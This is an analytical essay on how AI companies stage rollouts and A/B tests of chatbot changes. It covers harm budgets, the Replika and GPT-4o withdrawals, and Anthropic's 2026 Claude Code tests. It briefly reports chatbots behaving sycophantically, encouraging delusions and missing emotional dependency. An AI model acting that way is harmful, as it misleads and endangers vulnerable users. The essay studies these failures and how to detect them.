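A staged rollout lets a company look for common harms in a small group before looking for rare ones in a large group. By the rule of three, 300 users will probably reveal a harm that affects one person in 100, and 30,000 will probably reveal one that affects one in 10,000. In both cases, about three people are harmed before the company is likely to notice. If each stage is ten times as large as the one before, a harm that produced no cases in one stage will probably affect no more than about 30 people in the next. These numbers are small because the company waits between stages and stops when it sees a case. They apply only to harms that appear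 quickly and that the company can recognize as new.

*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft combined staged rollouts with A/B tests. The company released changes first to at most a few hundred staff, then to thousands of employees, then to tens or hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers, and finally to everyone else, running a separate A/B test at each stage. The early stages could detect only large changes, of about 10% in a measure such as crashes. With the volunteers, Microsoft could detect changes of 1% to 3%, and with the general public about 0.5%.

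Those figures are for things that happen often. In the psychosis example, 1,000 employees would have less than one case a week on average under either version. A test on a ring of 225,000 volunteers, split in half, could reliably detect only a rise of about 50% or more, and volunteers may not resemble other users. A new version can therefore pass the early rings with little or no evidence about whether it causes rare harms.

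*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft automated the gradual release of a new version to users. A test starts with a small percentage of users in one data center. Software compares the groups as often as every 15 minutes and ends the test if an important measure becomes unacceptably bad. If nothing has gone wrong after several hours, the software gives the new version to more users in more data centers. The final estimate usually uses one or two weeks of data.

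Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge that the early comparisons have too little power to detect the effects a team hopes for, and catch only egregious problems. These comparisons would detect within an hour that a chatbot had started insulting everyone. They would miss a chatbot that slowly encourages a few people's delusions, and each automatic increase would expose more such people to it. A few hours without an alert are a good reason to believe that the software works, but not that the chatbot's personality is safe.

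### Setting a budget for harm

Engineers often choose the size of each stage of a rollout by habit. Apple's App Store, for example, offers a fixed seven-day schedule. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that calculates each stage's size from how much damage a company is willing to risk. The paper defines damage as a loss to the business, but the same mathematics works for a count of people harmed.

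The total harm *R* is the sum, over everyone who receives the new version, of that person's outcome under the new version minus what it would have been under the old one. The company chooses a budget *H* and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm is designed to keep the probability that *R* reaches *H* at or below δ.

1. The company divides the tolerance among the stages. With ten equal stages and an overall tolerance of 5%, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%.
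2. It states what it expects the change to do and how uncertain it is. If it knows little, it enters a wide range of possible effects.
3. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains. It can only estimate this, because nobody can observe how a person with the new version would have fared with the old one.
4. It predicts the total harm for different sizes of test group and picks the largest size that keeps the risk of overspending within that stage's limit. The group can never exceed half of the users available. If even the smallest group is too risky, the algorithm gives the new version to nobody.
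5. The company assigns that many users at random, records what happens to both groups, updates its estimates and returns to the third step.

In the psychosis example, suppose the company sets a budget of 100 extra cases and allows a 0.5% risk of exceeding it in the first stage. It expects no effect, but its uncertainty about the change in the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The algorithm would allow a test group of about 177,000. If the company were ten times as uncertain, the limit would fall to about 19,000. Good tests before release can therefore justify a larger first group by reducing this uncertainty.

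A company may also hold back part of the budget. In one simulation, Li and colleagues limited the first five stages to 400 units of a 500-unit budget. When the new version began badly but improved, this reserve let the rollout grow faster later. They also compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, whose data scientists had not set a budget. One of the algorithm's schedules roughly matched theirs, which suggests that an outsider could infer from a company's rollout how much loss it was implicitly willing to accept.

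A budget limits harm but does not guarantee that the company will detect it. If the new personality raised the rate by a fifth, the test would, on average, use up a budget of 40 extra cases before it had an 80% chance of detecting the rise, even with a very large control group. A company with a budget this small should plan to stop when it is uncertain, because it will probably never have proof.

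The sum also lets benefits cancel harms. If a new version prevented 60 crises and caused 60 others, the algorithm would record no net harm. That is reasonable for revenue, but for psychosis the company would need to separately count the people who got worse, which is difficult when it sees each person under only one version. Someone also has to choose how many extra mental health crises to allow. An executive may find it disturbing to approve 100, but a company that releases an untested change accepts an unknown number without discussing it.

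### Harms that arrive late

The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it does badly when a change becomes more harmful with time. Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated releases for each of several scenarios, with a 5% tolerance. The algorithm exceeded its budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs when the new version was a steady improvement, and in 18.28% when the new version's effect got worse at every stage.

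Dependence on a chatbot could develop in this way. Suppose a company gives a new personality to 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% of users in successive weeks, and the harm takes five weeks to appear. By the time the first group shows signs of harm, half of all users have the new personality. Adding people to the test does not help, because testing 30 people for one day cannot show what happens to one person who uses the chatbot for 30 days. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) notes that measuring some effects requires keeping each user on the same version for weeks or months. A company changing a chatbot's personality should therefore keep the first group small for as long as the feared harm takes to develop, even if the results look good.

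### People outside the test

A chatbot can also harm people who never use it, but the formulas above count only harm to users. If a user followed its advice to cut off a relative or frighten a neighbor, the company's records would show only that the user was satisfied. Li and colleagues also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on which version another person gets. If users of the new version harm people in the control group, outcomes worsen in both groups and the difference between them shrinks. The company could interview families or study complaints from outsiders, but neither would produce the tidy counts these calculations need.

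### Testing the same people repeatedly

A visitor to Google, Bing or LinkedIn takes part in tens of tests at once, according to Kohavi and colleagues. They argue that even a very large site would run out of users if each person joined only one test. Most of these tests involve small changes to a page or a ranking, and the researchers rarely found unexpected interactions between them. Interactions seem more likely with chatbots. One team might test a warmer tone while another tests a longer memory, and a lonely user who gets both could become attached to the chatbot in a way that neither test would reveal alone.

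Earlier tests can also affect later ones on the same users. Companies check for this by giving two groups the same version, and they can reshuffle people if the groups differ. Reshuffling also keeps the same users from always getting changes first. But *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* notes that moving people in and out of a test can be "disorienting". Reshuffling would also hide any harm that takes months to build up.

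Separate harm budgets for each test can add up to a large total. Twenty tests that each allow 100 extra cases of harm allow 2,000 together. To limit the total, a company needs a single budget for all its tests. It also needs a record of how many risky changes each user has already been exposed to.

### Whether to oversample vulnerable people

Rare harms are concentrated among vulnerable people, so a company could detect them faster by including more of those people in the test. Suppose it could identify users whose weekly rate of psychosis or mania was 7%, a hundred times the average, and the new personality again raised the rate by a fifth. The test would need only about 5,700 people in each group instead of 616,000.

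The smaller test would still cause about 80 extra cases, almost as many as the 86 in a random sample. Detecting a proportional rise depends on the number of cases, so the company needs roughly the same number whichever users it tests. Oversampling would spare hundreds of thousands of people a risk that was tiny for each of them, and put nearly all the harm on people who were already ill or close to it. It would reduce the number of cases substantially only if the new version were dangerous to this group alone, because other users' crises would then only make the effect harder to detect.

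To select vulnerable users, the company would also have to infer people's mental health from their private conversations. It would also be testing on vulnerable people when it could learn the same thing from a less vulnerable group, which the Declaration of Helsinki generally rules out in medical research. But vulnerable users would have the most to gain from going first if the company had good evidence that the new version was safer for people in crisis, as OpenAI had from its difficult test conversations in October 2025.

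Excluding vulnerable users from every test would not protect them, because the full release would then be their first exposure, with nobody watching for its effects on them. For a change of unknown risk, a company can first have clinicians grade the model's replies in difficult conversations, then run a test that includes vulnerable users in their ordinary proportion and examine their results separately. With 0.07% of users in this position, a test group of 100,000 would contain about 70 of them. Even if none of them came to a new kind of harm, the rate among people like them could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three.

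## Taking a personality away: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o after GPT-5

A company can test a new personality carefully and still not know what will happen when it takes the old one away. The risk of removing a personality falls on existing users, most heavily on those attached to it. Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend or partner, removed its characters' sexual behavior in February 2023. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Both companies partly reversed their changes after users protested.

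### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika had reason to know that some people depended on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the app had earlier begun charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on public forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, citing risks to minors and the lack of a proper age check. An update that month removed erotic roleplay for adults, including those far from Italy. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some of them experienced this as a romantic rejection. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, denied at the time that the Italian ban had prompted the change. If the purpose was to protect minors, adults lost the feature partly because the company could not reliably tell who was a minor.

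Users found their companions unrecognizable, according to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, and negative posts on Reddit remained more common for almost a month. In a survey shortly after the update, people who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who already felt low might have been more likely to see a change.

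In late March 2023, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 return to the old version and get their companions back. Newer users did not have this option, so they could not form the same kind of attachment. Italy fined Replika's parent company, Luka, 5 million euros in 2025.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI had publicized the new model, but the removal of GPT-4o was a surprise. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from each account when it received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in a GPT-5 model. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy,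 which suggests that the company did not expect anyone to mourn it.

Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

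Lai also found that people objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about rights, such as choice or consent, compared with about 15% of the other posts. This is weak evidence that the lack of choice caused the protest, because 31 posts is a small sample, the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who complain of being forced are likely to mention choice anyway.

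On August 8, chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that it was back on every paid plan by August 12. Free users did not get it back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. He also wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on had been a mistake.

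### How Reddit users reacted

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues treated the two updates as natural experiments, meaning events that researchers study but did not arrange. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, and Boles describes its method and results. The researchers analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

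| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts mentioning mental health, among those expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

Expressions of sadness and anger about loss also rose in both forums. The reaction was stronger among Replika users, as one would expect of an app built for intimate relationships. But the difference may also be partly because OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within a week, so most of the 30 days after the GPT-5 update came after that partial reversal.

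The figures describe posts rather than people, so a vocal minority could have produced much of the change. If a forum normally had 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative, and an update prompted 20 more negative posts while nothing else changed, the negative share would rise to 33%, the same as in the ChatGPT forum. Some of the negative posts in the ChatGPT forum were probably not about grief, because GPT-5 launched with a fault that sent requests to the wrong model. The comparison has no control group that kept the old version, so it cannot separate these causes.

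De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users select themselves and are more likely than others to be heavy users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person. Using the word "depressed" in a post also does not mean that a user is clinically depressed. The 15% and 20% apply only to posts that expressed attachment-related loss, so they do not mean that the updates harmed the mental health of 15% of ChatGPT users or 20% of Replika users. The study makes it credible that both updates upset some attached users, but it cannot be used to estimate how many people were seriously harmed.

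A small random test before the removal could not easily have answered that question either, because strongly attached users are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To learn what a removal does to users, a company would have to test it on people who regularly choose the old version and follow them for weeks.

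### Sending sensitive messages to another model

Paying users who selected GPT-4o that autumn did not always get it. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whatever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend more time working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they followed safety rules more consistently.

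In late September, after strong reactions from GPT-4o's users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. In a statement quoted by Willison, he said it could switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system chose a model for each message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

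This method selects people by what they write. Someone who asked GPT-4o for a recipe would still get GPT-4o, while someone who confided in it might get a reply from a different model. The test therefore mainly affected people in distress and people who used the chatbot for emotional support. OpenAI had a good reason to choose people in distress, who stood to gain most from safer replies. But a system that looks for emotional topics will also select people who are only sad or affectionate, and they may lose a familiar personality without needing the protection. People who notice that they get colder replies when they confide in the chatbot may also stop confiding in it, which would make later distress harder to detect.

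Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 21% of the posts that contained a demand, users asked the company to stop or reverse changes to the model's behavior, including this switching. A language model sorted the posts and the reliability checks are unfinished, so the percentage is approximate.

### The withdrawal in 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It argued that newer models now offered the warmth and creative support people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that some organizations could keep it longer inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

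| Date | What happened | Who could still use GPT-4o afterward |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT | API customers, and accounts that had not yet received GPT-5 |
| August 12, 2025 | OpenAI finished restoring it for subscribers | All paying plans, and API customers |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers in custom GPTs, and API customers |
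| April 3, 2026 | Access through custom GPTs ended | API customers |

OpenAI scheduled the earliest API version of GPT-4o to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the API altogether on January 14, 2027.

OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% represented. Applied to 800 million weekly users, it would be 800,000 people, but the company was counting daily users, of whom there are fewer. However, someone might rely on GPT-4o without opening it every day.

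The figure is also a poor measure of the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users had been unable to select it for six months. If one in twenty of the users OpenAI counted had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Paying users also had to select the model themselves, since it was no longer the default. The low figure is a fair argument about the cost of maintaining an old model, but it does not show that few people would be badly affected. Those who still chose GPT-4o after six months were probably among the most attached to it.

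### Whether keeping GPT-4o was safer

The case for removing GPT-4o rests on how it answered people in distress. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare its answers in difficult conversations with those of an October update to GPT-5. The updated model gave 39% fewer undesired answers about severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. The evidence was weaker when GPT-5 launched in August. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported a reduction of more than 25% in poor responses to mental health emergencies.

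Outside research suggests that GPT-5-mini is safer than GPT-4o in some ways and less safe in others. For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models in 14 emotional scenarios, repeating each five times. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored almost equally on empathy (8.73 and 8.83). GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing crises (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding harmful or unqualified advice (9.28 against 9.70). When the scripted user was a child who had harmed themselves, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

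Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behavior for lost empathy. Their evidence does not establish this, because they tested a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o as the default, and their scripted conversations did not reproduce a user's history with a chatbot. Empathetic replies can still sound wrong to someone who has spent a year talking to a different model.

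The effects of keeping a companion are mixed as well. De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and make them more resilient. In Fortune (2026), psychologist Stephanie Johnson suggests that isolated or neurodivergent people may benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. But Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit. Their posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by statistically matched people. Despite the matching, people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to seek a companion.

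A company cannot directly compare the harm of keeping GPT-4o with the harm of removing it, because the evidence for the first is a count of bad replies and the evidence for the second is a count of unhappy posts. Both risks can also affect the same person. Someone who talks to GPT-4o every night about suicide may get a dangerous answer if the company keeps the model, and may lose their main source of comfort if the company removes it.

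Users' attachment to a model should not give them a veto over safety changes, because the models that encourage the most dependence would then be the hardest to withdraw. But attachment does affect how a company should withdraw a model. Lai argues that companies that cultivate companion-like personalities should not treat a withdrawal as a purely technical replacement, and the argument is persuasive even if the company never intended the attachment. OpenAI knew by August 2025 that some people depended on GPT-4o, as it had written publicly that month that the model sometimes failed to recognize emotional dependency.

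How quickly a company should withdraw a model depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model is encouraging delusions, waiting two months exposes people to two more months of it, and OpenAI was right to roll back the April 2025 sycophancy update quickly. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o to millions of subscribers within days of removing it that August, so it is hard to argue that the danger was too urgent to allow a transition period.

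### Notice and transition

OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers only 15 days' notice in 2026, although it had promised plenty. Organizations using custom GPTs had 64 days. They may have had complicated systems to move, but people who relied on the model for daily support also had to adjust, and might have needed more time.

Users protested even when OpenAI gave notice. According to Wu, posting peaked around the final withdrawal, which was announced in advance, rather than the first, which came without warning. But by the final withdrawal the campaign was organized and the loss looked permanent, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the notice helped. In nearly half of the posts that made a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain and take responsibility for its decisions. They asked for access to the model in about as many, and for compensation or similar redress in only about 1%. OpenAI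 could therefore have provided some of what these users wanted at little expense.

*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes a similar case in China. In July 2026, on the day new rules took effect, at least two platforms removed humanlike companions that users had created. The rules prohibit encouraging emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors, but adults lost their companions too. A graduate student saw the notice 12 days before the removal. The platform let people save screenshots or transfer their conversations to another app, but she could not transfer hers because someone else had created the character. A restaurant owner knew the date but had been too busy to think about saying goodbye, and her last message, telling her companion to wait for her to come home, failed to send.

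Notice is more useful when people can do something with the time. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) finds that no platform has deliberately designed how an AI relationship should end. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a research summary on OpenAI's user forum, lists possible measures, including readable copies of conversations, a gradual "sunset" period and a review of psychological effects before major updates. These proposals are sensible, but researchers have yet to show that they reduce distress.

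A company could test which transition works best by randomly giving some users one month of notice and others three, then asking both groups how they had coped. The old model would have to be safe enough to keep for three months. This test would fit Meyer's defense of low-risk experiments if the company then extended the shorter period for people who needed it, but randomly withdrawing a companion from some users without warning would not fit that defense.

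Some campaigners want to keep GPT-4o permanently. In October 2026, one proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights under a suitable license, without its training data or methods, according to 量子位. This would let people keep using the model without OpenAI having to run it. But OpenAI could then no longer send a dangerous conversation to a safer model or withdraw a version that turned out to be harmful.

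### Choosing a personality, and paying for the choice

OpenAI's longer-term answer was to let people choose a base style for the new models, such as "Friendly", and adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. This should help people who mainly missed GPT-4o's tone, and it lets a company improve how a model handles crises without making it talk to everyone in the same way. It helps less if, as Rui's companion felt, the relationship was tied to one particular model. In 28% of the posts where Wu found a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the writer argued that nothing available was an equivalent replacement.

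Companies can also retire the replacements. OpenAI said users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1, which it released in November 2025 and retired from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. A personality setting protects attached users only if its behavior stays reasonably stable when the company changes the underlying model.

In August 2025, only paying users could return to GPT-4o. Running an extra model costs money, and OpenAI limited another model, GPT-4.5, to its $200 plan because it used so much computing power. Charging for a model that some people simply prefer is reasonable. But GPT-4o had been the default for free users for more than a year, and those who became attached to it needed a transition as much as subscribers did. Some would have been unable to afford a $20 monthly subscription.

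A company also can't tell from payment who can use the old model safely. A subscriber in crisis could go back to GPT-4o, while a free user who only wanted help with a novel could not. Replika's rule fit the purpose better because it let people return if they had used the old version. OpenAI could have offered GPT-4o for a limited time to everyone who had used it regularly, with the same protection in dangerous conversations, and charged only those who wanted to keep it longer.

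## Free or paying users: the Claude Code tests of 2026

Paying for a chatbot sometimes protects people from a change in its behavior, as it did for the ChatGPT subscribers who got GPT-4o back, but it did not protect users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code had no free tier in early 2026, so untested changes reached only paying customers. Individuals subscribed to Pro for $20 a month or Max for $100 or $200. Organizations bought Team or Enterprise plans, and some customers paid by usage through an API key.

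### The test that shortened plans

A user can ask Claude Code for a plan before it edits a program, then check and correct the plan. In March 2026 a developer who posts as ramoz and paid $200 a month found that an unannounced A/B test had made these plans much shorter, and objected in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (2026).

The post reached the discussion site Hacker News on March 14, and the Anthropic engineer who had run the test explained it there. Subscribers have a limited allowance of Claude Code use in a given period, and long plans use up some of it. The engineer hypothesized that shorter plans would make people hit these rate limits less often while getting similar results. The test had several variants, and the developer was one of a few thousand people in the strictest, which capped plans at 40 lines. Early results showed little effect on rate limits, so the engineer ended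 the test.

A few thousand people were probably enough to answer that question. If 3,000 people had each version and 20% of them normally hit a limit in a given week, the test could reliably detect a fall to about 17%. But the hypothesis was also that users would get similar results, and the engineer's explanation included no figures on that. Someone can lose hours of work when a plan leaves out a step, and a count of rate limits would not measure that loss.

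Commenters disagreed about how bad this was. One thought it "a little much" to describe the test as silent experimentation and to bring up Meta, Facebook's owner, but still found it unacceptable for a test to make the tool far less effective. Another argued that A/B tests are a particular problem for AI models, whose results are already hard to reproduce. The developer later softened the post.

The test meets some of Meyer's conditions for experimenting without consent. The risk was fairly low, and the people in it would have benefited if shorter plans had let them work longer. However, Meyer would allow a company to skip consent only where asking for it would spoil the result. Anthropic could probably have told people about the shorter plans, and let them switch back, while still counting how often they hit their limits. The number who switched back would also have helped show whether the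 plans were too short.

### Three changes outside any test

Anthropic made three other changes to Claude Code that spring without an A/B test. It described them in an April 23 postmortem, an engineering report on what had gone wrong.

| Change | Released | How Anthropic found the problem | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | Users said the tool seemed less intelligent | From April 7 |
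| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | March 26 | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition | April 10 |
| Limits of 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies | April 16 | A wider set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them | April 20 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company knew about the loss of intelligence but misjudged how much users would mind.

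Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that Anthropic had announced it in a dialog box and let people opt out. One user replied that they had not known about it until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic then added more notices and a clearer control, but most users stayed on medium. Because most people keep the default, the company that sets it largely decides which setting they use.

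Staff had little chance of noticing some of these problems. According to Anthropic's help page *Claude Code power user tips*, the Claude Code team uses high effort for everything, so the new default would not have affected them. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug in idle sessions harder for staff to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

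The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general and inconsistent decline. A comparison group for each change would have made their effects easier to separate. Some customers did their own analysis. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*), examined 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 actions by the tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that the tool had shifted from reading code first to editing more quickly. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from the files without reducing it. Her description of the symptoms still fits the faults that Anthropic later confirmed.

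The plan test provoked an angry post, although its strictest variant reached only a few thousand people and the engineer ended it early. The lower reasoning effort was the default for all Max and Team subscribers for at least 34 days. This looks like Meyer's A/B illusion, but Anthropic had announced the lower effort, and people who noticed it could change it back. Nobody told the people in the plan test that their plans had changed, or why.

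### Business customers recovered first

The postmortem gives April 7 as the date Anthropic reversed the lower effort setting, but that is true for only some customers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the default returned to high that day for people on Team and Enterprise plans and those using an API key or a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers had to wait until the week of April 20, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). Someone paying $200 a month for Max got the old default back about two weeks later than someone on a Team plan.

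There was a reason to treat the groups differently, because greater effort uses up an allowance faster, and Anthropic had chosen medium effort partly to make subscribers' limits last longer. But longer reasoning also costs the company more, while an individual subscriber pays the same fee either way. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power, though the company denied degrading its models to cope with demand. Anthropic could have had both motives, since reducing effort saves the user's allowance and the company's money.

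Users also had unequal control over the effort setting. Claude Code users could raise it themselves, but Nolan reports that subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, could not change the default in Claude's desktop app or Cowork, a related tool for office tasks.

Organizations have since gained further ways to delay a change. From June 2026, Anthropic (2026) let administrators require an approved range of Claude Code versions. Later that year, the company moved people who had selected Claude Fable 5.1 to the current Fable model. It moved those on Pro and Max plans at once, but waited for the organization's permission on Team and Enterprise plans. Individuals could switch back, but only after the change had reached them. Protection depended less on how much people paid than on whether an employer negotiated for them and managed their software.

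### What a reset can repay

On April 23 Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which was a good remedy for one of the harms. The bug had made the system reprocess more of each conversation with every message, and Anthropic believes this made some people's limits run out faster than expected.

The reset did less for people who had lost work. It helped subscribers who had nearly used up their allowance the most, and did nothing for anyone who had already canceled in frustration. A partial refund would not have helped much either, because people can lose more by relying on a service than they pay for it. One day of a $200 monthly subscription costs less than $7, while a day of a developer's time can cost an employer hundreds of dollars.

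Refunds would help free users even less, since they have no fee to get back. A company that compensates people in proportion to what they pay would owe free users nothing, however much a test harmed them, which would give it a financial reason to experiment on them. It could instead offer everyone in a failed test the same credit, such as a month of a paid plan, though credit is poor compensation for bad medical advice or a mental health crisis.

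Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the tool less capable, it would add gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which the change stays in limited use before a wider release. These measures should reduce the number of people who encounter a fault, but the company did not announce how it would choose which users receive a change first.

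### Arguments for testing on free users

People who use a chatbot for free lose no money when a new version is worse. They can leave without giving up a subscription, and they get a service that costs the company money to provide. Many might accept occasional tests in return if the company asked them. Paying customers have bought the service and may have planned their work around it. A developer with a deadline, for example, cannot easily replace a tool that suddenly starts skipping steps.

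This argument works best for changes that make a service cheaper to run, such as shorter answers. A paying customer who gets less for the same price has more reason to feel cheated than a free user does. Whether the user pays matters much less when a change could make the chatbot dangerous, for example by making it encourage delusions, which is no more acceptable when the user has a free account.

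Payment is also a poor measure of how much someone depends on a chatbot. A subscriber may use one to plan holidays, while a free user may depend on it to write job applications in a second language. Among paying users, the risk from a fault depends on how they work. InfoQ quotes a user who warned that people can correct a drop in quality while talking to the tool, but that in an automated process it can go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". If the faulty code ends up in a product, it may harm people who have never used Claude Code.

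A company that wants to protect people who rely on its product could choose test users by how much they rely on it. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it tested removing Claude Code from the $20 plan. According to the company's head of growth, the test covered about 2% of new individual signups and did not affect existing Pro and Max subscribers. These new users had not yet built anything around the tool. However, Anthropic also changed its public pricing page, which suggested that everyone would soon have to pay at least $100 a month for Claude Code. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) describes the alarm this caused and the hour he spent trying to find out what had happened. The company restored the page within hours and called the change a mistake, but the test seems to have continued. A test on a small group can therefore alarm many other users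 if they see signs of it without an explanation.

### What free users cannot choose

Free users can leave a product easily only if they have an alternative. Willison points out that the difference between $20 and $100 a month is significant for most people, especially outside high-salary countries. For some people, even $20 is too much. They can switch to another free product, but if every company tested on its free users first, switching would not let them avoid the tests.

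Free users also have fewer ways to avoid a bad version without leaving the service. In January 2026, only paying subscribers could use ChatGPT's model selector, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). In May, OpenAI removed canvas, a separate space for writing and coding, from its GPT-5.5 models. Paid users could keep it for a limited time by using older models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Subscribers who disliked an experimental version could often have switched to another model, an option free users lacked.

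Free plans probably also include more teenagers and people with little money, since a subscription usually requires a bank card and a monthly payment. If a company tested only on free users, those groups would bear more of the risk even though nobody had deliberately chosen them, which would conflict with fair selection of test subjects.

Paying users already get better models and more use of them. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from Free and Go users to its reasoning models (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). In September 2026, it moved Go subscribers' voice conversations to a smaller model and gave users on its $200 plan unlimited use of the larger one (OpenAI, *ChatGPT kiadasi megjegyzesek*, 2026, the Hungarian edition of its release notes). Companies can reasonably charge for capability, but if they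 also tested risky changes on free users first, subscribers would be paying for safety as well, and the people least able to pay would face the risks first to protect everyone else.

That safety might be less than subscribers expected, because free users use chatbots differently. OpenAI introduced automatic switching to reasoning models with GPT-5. According to chief executive Sam Altman's figures, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of free users who used reasoning models then rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before that change, a fault in a reasoning model would have reached at least seven times as large a share of subscribers as of free users. A test limited to free users could have missed the fault, and subscribers would then have met it on full release.

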